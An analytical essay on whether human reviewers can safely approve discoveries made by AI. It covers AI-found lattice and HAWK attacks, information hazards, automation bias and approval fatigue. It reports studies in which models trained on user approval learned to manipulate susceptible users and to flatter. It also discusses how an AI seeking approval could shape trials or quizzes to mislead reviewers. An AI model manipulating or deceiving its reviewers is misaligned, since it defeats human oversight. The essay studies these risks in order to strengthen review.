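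Those models are now very old, and any serious panel would take more than a few minutes. But later work suggests that the problem is broader. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a check on the average user would have found little wrong. OpenAI saw a milder version in a real product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Højmark and colleagues' 2026 experiments on o3 suggest that, with more training, a model's honesty can depend more on what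 it thinks its grader wants.

In the story experiment, Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the AI arguing for the true answer more than it helped its opponent. A single AI that writes its own report has no opponent, so reviewers have less protection against a convincing mistake.

Operators can reduce the pressure by never using approvals as a reward in training. The laboratory's AI would still find out which reports get approved, because it gets its robot arms back only after an approval. If it keeps notes, it could work out within a few months that the chemist approves reports with a neat graph and sends back those that list every failed run. The operators could keep such lessons out of the notes, or have a second reviewer who sees only the instrument records.

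## Can reviewers tell whether acting on a correct discovery is safe?

Even if the chemist's tests confirm that ordinary lamps make the filler reactive, the company still has to decide whether to run the new process in a full-sized tank and whether to publish the theory. Reviewers can compare a proof with the statement it is meant to prove, but the safety of acting on a discovery depends on everything anyone may later do with it, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

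The claims that a discovery is unsafe and that it is safe also have different logical forms. Write $U$ for all the uses that anyone could make of the discovery:

$$\text{unsafe: } \exists\, u \in U : \text{harmful}(u) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall\, u \in U : \neg\,\text{harmful}(u)$$

A single example is enough to prove the first claim but not the second. If a test tank overheats, that settles the question for that tank. The second claim can't be proved by checking every item in $U$ either, because nobody has a complete list. In practice, "safe" means that competent people looked for a harmful use and didn't find one in the time they had.

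Cryptographers are used to this problem. They trust most encryption because capable people have tried and failed to break it, so any new mathematics might matter to them. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) points out that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it. In November 2026, a panel had to work out the security implications of a result from Anthropic.

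### What the lattice attack does

A large quantum computer could break RSA and the other systems that now protect most internet traffic. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore adopted replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem looks like school algebra with small mistakes added:

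$$b = As + e \pmod q$$

Everyone can see the table of numbers $A$ and the answers $b$. The secret is $s$, and $e$ is a set of small random errors. Anyone could solve for $s$ without the errors, but with them an attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position, which is extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by using a *structured* lattice, in which the table repeats itself. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, $A$ has 512 rows and 512 columns, or 262,144 entries, but most rows are shifted copies of others with some signs changed, so 1,024 numbers are enough to describe the whole table. The repetition might also help an attacker.

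Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattice problems. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* explains that the attack affects Ring-LWE and Module-LWE but not the unstructured version. An unreleased Claude model found the results. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* mentions that the main claims come with a formalisation in Lean.

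The algorithm's running time is *quasi-polynomial*, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the lattice gets bigger. It can still be far slower at any size that people use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that the best old attack takes $2^{0.3n}$ steps on a lattice of dimension $n$ and the new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$:

| Dimension | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | $2^{154}$ | $2^{729}$ |
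| 1,024 | $2^{307}$ | $2^{1000}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{1229}$ | $2^{1728}$ |
| 8,192 | $2^{2458}$ | $2^{2197}$ |
| 16,384 | $2^{4915}$ | $2^{2744}$ |

The new attack beats the old one only from about dimension 7,000, where neither is feasible. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". Cryptographers still care about this one because, as the table shows, larger keys add much less security against it than against the old attack, whose exponent doubles when the dimension doubles.

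### The panel's verdict

Anthropic shared its findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. A new panel of 21 cryptographers, called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its assessment on 30 November, the same day Anthropic released the papers. Some of its members therefore had the material for up to two weeks before the assessment came out.

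The panel found that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not be enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second for the age of the universe would complete only a 36-digit number of them. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as the number of quantum bits needed, but other reports of the assessment give it as operations.) Older attacks on the two standards need far less computing power, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* notes that those are impractical too. Anthropic also found no better attack that runs on an ordinary computer.

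The panel still expects people to improve the attack soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel sees the key question as whether improvements could ever reduce the work needed to break the actual standards. The invented formulas show why this is hard to rule out. Replacing the cube in the new attack's exponent with a square would reduce the work at dimension 512 from $2^{729}$ to $2^{81}$, far below the old attack's $2^{154}$. Nobody knows whether the real algorithm can be improved this way, and nobody can run it to check because the computer it needs doesn't exist.

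The panel made its task easier by comparing two courses of action instead of judging whether the discovery is safe. It recommended that organisations continue to adopt the new standards, because waiting would leave them with systems that a quantum computer could break much more easily. It also advised combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that their owners can replace a weakened scheme quickly. This advice would remain fairly sound even if the attack improved. A chemist could likewise compare the new coating process with the company's current one without having to foresee everything the theory might lead to.

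Anthropic's own assessment was similarly mixed. It still calls ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest schemes available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

### How the rumours got ahead of the review

By the time the panel reported, many people already believed that AI had broken the internet's encryption. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* traces the story to 25 November, when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, posted that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Aaronson also wrote that week about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use.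 That reassurance spread less widely. *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November.

Three days later, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the panel's new website. The site named 21 eminent cryptographers and promised advice on how to disclose a break, but gave no findings. Weis then explained that the panel was independent and that he wasn't announcing anything. Knodel finds it somewhat ironic that people took the existence of a body for calm communication as evidence of a catastrophe.

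Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said Anthropic's paper had been part of a briefing, also failed to keep its title secret when he posted a hash of it on 29 November. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Nobody can reverse the computation, but anyone can hash likely titles and look for a match. Hoskinson hadn't added random characters to prevent this, and someone had found the title by 7:10 the next morning.

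Anthropic published the paper that evening. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Others blamed Anthropic for keeping the paper secret at all.

The secrecy probably did some good, because the panel's assessment was ready when the papers came out. But the reviewers had no public answer over the weekend, when people were asking whether their bank was safe. The scare could also do practical harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *Anthropic's Infeasible Attack Is No Reason to Delay Quantum-Resistant Encryption* warns that executives who remember only the headlines may put off the switch to the new standards. An approval gate would need a short statement ready from the first day of a review,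 in case news of the discovery leaks.

### A scheme that had passed its reviews

Four months earlier, an AI had shown how experts can misjudge safety. HAWK, a digital signature scheme submitted to NIST as another defence against quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in lattices.

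The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice, which is a transformation that leaves the lattice unchanged, just as a snowflake looks the same after a sixth of a turn. Experts already knew to look for a certain kind of extra symmetry, because earlier research had proved that anyone who could find one efficiently could use it for an attack. That research left open whether the lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Two of the AI's agents tried the idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

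The Hacker News (2026) gives the revised estimates for all three sizes of HAWK. The smallest size measures attack steps and the other two count elementary quantum or logical operations, so the rows aren't directly comparable:

| Version | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

Attacking the smallest version of HAWK now takes about 67 million times fewer steps. An ordinary computer can complete the remaining $2^{38}$, or roughly 275 billion, and Anthropic published code that carries out the attack. Attacks on the larger versions are still impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal.

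Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours later, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, which adds that they had already had weeks to check the mathematics. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins and later a member of the review panel, wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that HAWK had stood a real chance of becoming a standard.

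Publishing a working attack was safe here because nobody used HAWK. If Claude had found the same symmetry after banks had adopted the scheme, publishing the attack could have let criminals forge signatures. To judge whether publishing a discovery is safe, reviewers therefore also need to know who relies on the affected system and how quickly those users could switch to another.

The case also suggests that a finding of "no known attack" should have a date on it. The first reviewers weren't careless, but somebody later searched with a better tool. An approval based on a search that found no harmful uses gets weaker whenever a more capable AI becomes available to search again.

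### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hardest discoveries to judge are those that don't look like a threat to anything. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of $n$ switches and a list of rules, each involving three of them, and the task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method must be exponential in the worst case:

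$$\text{time} \ge 2^{cn} \text{ for some constant } c > 0$$

OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every such $c$. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model reached the proof on 16 October and that Lean accepted it the next day. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organise the review, but asked people not to treat their involvement as certification.

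A reviewer asked whether this result was safe to publish could have quickly established that it doesn't break any existing encryption, as NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* explains. The indirect consequences take longer to assess. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 published papers had assumed the hypothesis, and somebody has to go through what followed from it problem by problem.

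*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) did this for a group of problems about networks. The faster method carries over to Independent Set, the problem of choosing points in a network so that no two are directly linked. It doesn't obviously carry over when the chosen points must form one connected piece, even though that is a one-line change to the problem. The natural way to express connection as a 3-SAT puzzle needs about $n \log n$ switches instead of $n$. With 1,000 points, that is about 10,000 switches, so the new method would beat trying all $2^{1000}$ selections only if it cut the exponent to less than a tenth of the number of switches.

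There is no public evidence that the lattice attack was built on the disproof, though it came only a few weeks later. Anthropic's announcement of the lattice papers doesn't mention the hypothesis, and the methods are quite different. OpenAI's algorithm solves logic puzzles on an ordinary computer, while the lattice attack needs a quantum computer and depends on the repeating pattern in a structured lattice. Writing a real lattice problem as a 3-SAT puzzle would probably take millions of switches, which would outweigh any saving.

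A reviewer in October could hardly have predicted the lattice attack from the disproof, but someone reviewing structured lattices would have had much better warning. In June, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recalled on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that he had pointed out weaknesses in related lattice problems in February 2014. He also described a 2025 paper by Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song with a fast quantum attack on an earlier encryption system that used the same structure as ML-KEM. A reviewer could have used these warnings to identify suspect schemes, but not to predict which new theorem would threaten them.

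This suggests that reviewers at the approval gate should both ask what a discovery makes possible and check it against a list they keep of important systems that rest on unproved assumptions. The second task is more manageable, because there are far fewer assumptions behind banking than things a theorem might lead to.

Refusing publication would have achieved little in this case. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its own model had reached a nearly identical disproof, also on 16 October. Once a result is out, its consequences also spread quickly. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), a paper from the following month, already cites other papers on the new algorithms and their consequences.

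### Information that is risky to know

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *information hazard* for a risk that arises because true information becomes known or usable. A recipe for a poison is one example, but a hint can also create the risk. If people learn only that a lock has a flaw, its owners can replace it, but burglars also learn that the lock is worth studying.

The US National Security Agency faced this question on 2 December. The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* reports the agency's warning that leading AI companies had made discoveries that could weaken some security protections in use today. The government said there was no immediate, widespread threat and didn't reveal what the discoveries were. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Encryption Scare* notes that they seem to be separate from the lattice papers. Many people had just concluded from the panel's assessment that there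 was nothing to worry about, but the panel had examined only Anthropic's papers.

People who receive a warning without details have to act on trust, and they may not be ready to. At an encryption conference in Amsterdam the next day, nobody raised a hand when a speaker asked who in the audience had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most widely used kinds.

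A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Earlier in 2026, a Google team used one to publish an improved quantum attack on encryption without showing how the attack worked. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compared this with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and kept the answer out of the journals. The technique could let many people confirm that a dangerous discovery is correct while few of them know its details. But those who judge its safety still have to read the method to look for harmful uses.

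Biologists have tried other compromises. In 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In December, a US advisory board of scientists and security experts recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. In March, after reviewing revised versions, the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

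The board had some good reasons for changing its verdict. The revised papers clarified how dangerous the viruses were, and officials had found no workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. Still, the board reached opposite verdicts on the same experiments within four months, and a third of its members disagreed with the second verdict on one of the papers. The pause mattered because publication can't be undone, so if the board had approved the papers in December and changed its mind in March, it could have done nothing about it.

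### Yudkowsky's argument

The reviewers in all these cases were at least working in a field that people understood. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that this won't last. An advanced AI's output affects the world through a long chain of causes that people only partly understand, and a system smarter than its reviewers will consider options they would never think of. They therefore can't inspect the output and work out whether its consequences will be good. Yudkowsky has compared this to showing an engineer of a thousand years ago the design of an air conditioner. The engineer could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then.

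In the second half of the argument, Yudkowsky says he thinks that no output simple enough for people to check would be powerful enough to make the world safe from other advanced AIs. That half doesn't apply to an approval gate with a more modest aim, such as letting a laboratory use a new coating, but the first half still does.

One reply is that checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. HAWK's team didn't have to be as inventive as the AI that attacked their scheme, because they could run the code and watch it recover a key. This kind of check works well for showing that something is dangerous. It works much less well for showing that something is safe, because no single run is enough, and Yudkowsky's claim is about consequences. His air conditioner example suggests a weaker version of the reply. The medieval engineer couldn't have predicted the cold air but could have felt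 it within a minute of switching the machine on.

Reviewers can also approve a use without approving the whole theory. The chemist doesn't have to know every consequence of the new chemistry to decide that one compound may go into one reactor, away from light. Approving only that use greatly reduces the number of things that can go wrong, as long as the permission really limits what happens. It offers no protection once the theory is public, because anyone can then choose how to use it. It also fails if the approved step has an effect that the reviewers don't know how to look for.

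The third reply is to start small and keep the ability to stop, as with the bounded pilots that Yang and colleagues recommend. NIST's competitions work this way on a large scale. Cryptographers propose schemes, other researchers try to break them for years, and only the schemes that survive go into use. A laptop could break SIKE, another candidate, in an hour. Expert reviewers had missed the weaknesses in both SIKE and HAWK, but neither failure forced the world to replace its encryption, because nobody was yet expected to rely on them.

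Trials protect people from honest mistakes better than from an adversary, because an AI that wanted a harmful plan approved could design one that behaves well in every small trial. Yudkowsky's argument seems hard to answer for a system that is far more capable than its reviewers and not known to share their aims. It is much weaker for today's systems and ordinary discoveries, where reviewers can see most of the relevant mechanisms and a bad surprise usually means a ruined batch or a missed deadline. Some discoveries can't be tried on a small scale, so reviewers have to rely on argument.

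### When the safety argument may be wrong

Before testing the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, physicists had to judge whether it was safe. Some worried that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to ignite the whole atmosphere. They satisfied themselves that it wouldn't, and a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument. Air that hot loses energy as radiation faster than nitrogen fusion could supply it. Even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains, and the margin was that small only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce over a large enough volume. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

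American weapons scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Very able people in the same field had made both calculations, and both looked sound beforehand.

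Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this worry into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the safety argument is sound:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

A safety report normally gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose that is one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 when it does. Then:

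$$P(X) \approx 10^{-9} + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-7}$$

The real risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change the total. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by another route helps much more, provided the two don't share their mistakes:

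| Safety arguments | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One | About 1 in 10 million |
| Two, with independent flaws | About 1 in 900 million |
| Two, where a flaw in the first means a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw in the second | About 1 in 90 million |

The reviews of particle colliders took this approach. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, some people feared it might create a tiny black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety group at CERN, the laboratory that built it, replied in 2008 that since the Earth formed, cosmic rays had produced as many similar collisions here as about a hundred thousand runs of the collider's whole programme. This argument is incomplete because anything a cosmic ray creates is moving so fast that it may pass straight through the planet, while something made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano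 therefore made a separate argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such an object and which astronomers can see have survived for a very long time.

The weak point of the formula is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is nearly always a guess. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most things that people fail to prove safe are harmless. Someone who picks a high enough number can use the formula to forbid anything. The formula is most useful for deciding where reviewers should focus, and for discoveries whose worst outcome is so bad that even one chance in ten million matters.

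A flaw rate of one in 1,000 would be very optimistic for cryptography, given how many of NIST's candidates have failed. The rate for a chemical engineer's calculation may be no better. Suppose the chemist's figures for the full-sized tank give a one-in-a-million chance of a fire, one calculation in 50 contains a serious error, and a tank based on a wrong calculation catches fire one time in 20. The chance of a fire is then about one in 1,000, almost all from the errors. The chemist should ask a colleague to redo the calculation from the raw measurements. If the AI that made the discovery writes both versions, they are likely to share mistakes, which makes the second a much weaker check than it seems.

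## Does review hold up when reports are many and time is short?

Having a colleague redo a calculation can take a morning, which is manageable for one discovery a month. But an AI that works around the clock might send several reports a day, and reviewers who fall behind will start to skim. They may also trust the AI too readily, which is known as automation bias. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

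### What people do with a machine's advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that alerted them to most of the events requiring a response. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. Both groups had the same gauges.

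Doctors make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with good advice | Correct ratings with bad advice |
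|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most accurate group was misled on more than half of the mammograms that came with bad advice. If ten good suggestions can build that much trust, two years of good reports from the laboratory's AI could build much more.

Training doesn't reliably prevent people from being misled by an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than the others.

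The evidence is mixed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant raised the share in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

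People also defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for the approval gate, because new theories are among the hardest things to check.

### What users of coding agents approve

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so the low rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test reviewers on a request with a known right answer, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request partway through each person's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

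The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own automatic reviewer, which it wanted to make the default. Still, the drop during a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

Fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who reviewed each action individually approved about 40% of those seven, even though making 18 decisions is not very tiring.

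Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 professional developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents or bad practices did this more often than those who didn't, so warning reviewers may not be enough.

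A report on a discovery gives a reviewer much more information than a permission request does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. People reject plans far more often than commands, so the chemist may read a full report more carefully, although careful reading takes hours.

### Thirty reviewers and no slack

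Suppose a company's AI systems send 40 reports a day and each takes six hours to review. All the rates here and in the next calculation are invented. At eight hours a day, the company needs:

$$\frac{40 \times 6}{8} = 30 \text{ full-time reviewers}$$

Those 30 people can only just keep pace. If 50 reports arrive on Monday, ten are still waiting on Tuesday morning. A quiet day helps only if there is a backlog to clear, because nobody can review a report before it arrives. If the reports arrive at random, a team that can clear exactly 40 a day will be about 75 reports behind on average after 250 working days, and the backlog will keep growing. Three more reviewers would reduce the average backlog to two or three reports.

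The number of reviewers needed depends on how many reports arrive and how long each review takes. If the AI systems also work at weekends and the reviewers don't, the company needs 42 people. If each review takes three hours, it needs 15, and a manager with a long queue will be tempted to decide that three hours is enough. One new theory often leads to several more, so discoveries may also come in clusters, which make backlogs worse.

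### One dangerous approval in 900

Now suppose that 1 report in 200 is dangerous, and that reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous reports and 10% of the harmless ones. The share of approvals that are dangerous is:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.005 \times 0.2}{0.005 \times 0.2 + 0.995 \times 0.9} \approx 0.0011$$

About 1 in 900 approved reports is dangerous. At 40 reports a day, the company handles 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. Fifty of those are dangerous, and the reviewers approve ten of them. Ten a year might be tolerable if each one ruins a tank at a coating company, but not if each one is a recipe for a nerve agent.

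The result is sensitive to how well the reviewers do and how common dangerous reports are:

| Assumption changed | Dangerous approvals a year | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 900 |
| Reviewers stop 50% of dangerous reports | 25 | 1 in 360 |
| Reviewers stop 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 43 | 1 in 210 |
| 1 report in 20 is dangerous | 100 | 1 in 90 |

With no review, 1 approval in 200 would be dangerous, so reviewers who did as badly as the testers would barely improve on that rate. The two calculations are also linked, because a team that halves the time per report to keep up with its queue will probably stop fewer of the dangerous ones.

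The reviewers also refuse 995 harmless reports a year to stop 40 dangerous ones. Only about 1 refusal in 26 is justified, so managers may conclude that the reviewers are too cautious. False alarms from the triggers would make this worse by adding more harmless reports.

### When arXiv ran out of moderators

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, shows what happens when submissions outgrow the people who check them. Its volunteer moderators decide whether a paper is suitable, which is much less work than deciding whether it is correct. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The second figure came with almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. If each paper had needed a six-hour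 review, that month's papers would have occupied nearly 1,400 full-time reviewers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Submissions still grew, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. A limit on each person can't control the total if more people submit papers. An approval gate that limited each AI system's reports would have the same weakness, since the company could run more systems, so any cap should apply to the company's total.

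Large numbers of weak submissions also delay the good ones. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames delays of days to weeks on a small number of authors who submit many poor papers. Some of them split a single study into several papers. A cap on reports would instead encourage an AI to combine several discoveries in one report, and a reviewer might then check the first discovery and skim the rest.

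### Teaching the reviewer before asking for approval

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a remedy for careless approvals. The AI would have to make sure that the person understands its reasons and the benefits and drawbacks of what it wants to do, and pressing "OK" wouldn't be enough. It might need to teach them the background first, and could quiz them to check that they had followed. Schulman's examples of actions that would need this included making a large payment and firing someone. The AI itself would enforce the rule, and he thought developers could start practising with it straight away, for example to protect users from phishing.

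In the laboratory, the AI would explain to the chemist how light can speed up a reaction, then ask what would happen to a batch of the old coating left beside a sunny window. A chemist who had only skimmed the report would probably get this wrong. The quiz would also record what the approver understood, which a signature doesn't. Having to teach would put some pressure on the AI to express its theory in terms people can follow.

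The AI teaching the chemist is also the one seeking approval, and it chooses what to explain and what to ask. The chemist could therefore get full marks on a false theory, or on a true theory whose worst consequence the AI left out. Good explanations don't remove this danger. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that giving reasons for an AI's advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. In the persuasion studies, models trained on human approval also became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

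The quiz would be better if someone else wrote it. A second AI, rewarded for finding faults, could write half the questions, or a colleague could ask the chemist to argue against the discovery. Some questions should have answers that the laboratory can test, such as how long a batch with half the filler takes to harden. All of this takes time, and if the teaching adds two hours to a six-hour review, the company needs 40 reviewers instead of 30.

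Schulman called his own idea "deeply flawed" and expected a lot of pressure to drop the rule because it slows work down. His prediction has since held for permission requests in coding agents. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically.

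His more serious objection was that regulators, once involved, would block things that AI systems should be allowed to do. He pointed to New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied to keep them. Every profession could ask for similar protection, and society would lose many of the benefits of AI. The approval gate is less exposed to this than Schulman's rule, because its reviewers judge whether a discovery is safe and have no reason to consider whose job it affects. But even without lobbying, reviewers are biased towards refusal, because everyone will know who approved a discovery that caused a fire, while the 995 harmless reports refused each year have no obvious victims. Requiring a written reason for each refusal, and letting a second reviewer overturn it, would help a bit.

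### Ways to lighten the load

Sorting the reports is the most promising way to save time. The company could apply the reversibility and harm test from *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* to the actions that a discovery makes possible. Suppose 28 of the 40 daily reports look harmless and get 15 minutes each, eight get the usual six hours, and the four most worrying get 20 hours, more than three times as long as before. Review would then take 135 hours a day and require 17 reviewers.

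Sorting may also make reviewers more reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 actions and then loses two percentage points with each further one. When this reviewer had to judge all 125 actions in a test set, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the riskiest 72% to the reviewer and allowed the rest automatically, 22% of the dangerous ones got through. These results follow from the assumed fatigue, so they don't show what share of actions would be best to send to real reviewers.

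This sorting has a weakness, because somebody has to estimate how dangerous a discovery is before anyone has reviewed it. If one in five dangerous reports goes into the 15-minute pile and reviewers there miss the danger, the company approves ten dangerous reports a year, as many as before. This is true even if reviewers catch every dangerous report in the other piles. Categories that are too broad send harmless reports to people, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework* warns, and very fine ones become a burden to maintain. The company also shouldn't downgrade a category merely because reviewers always approve its reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue.

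Written rules also settle fewer decisions than one would hope. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who had no rules. A company that marks most kinds of discovery "ask a reviewer" postpones its decisions in the same way.

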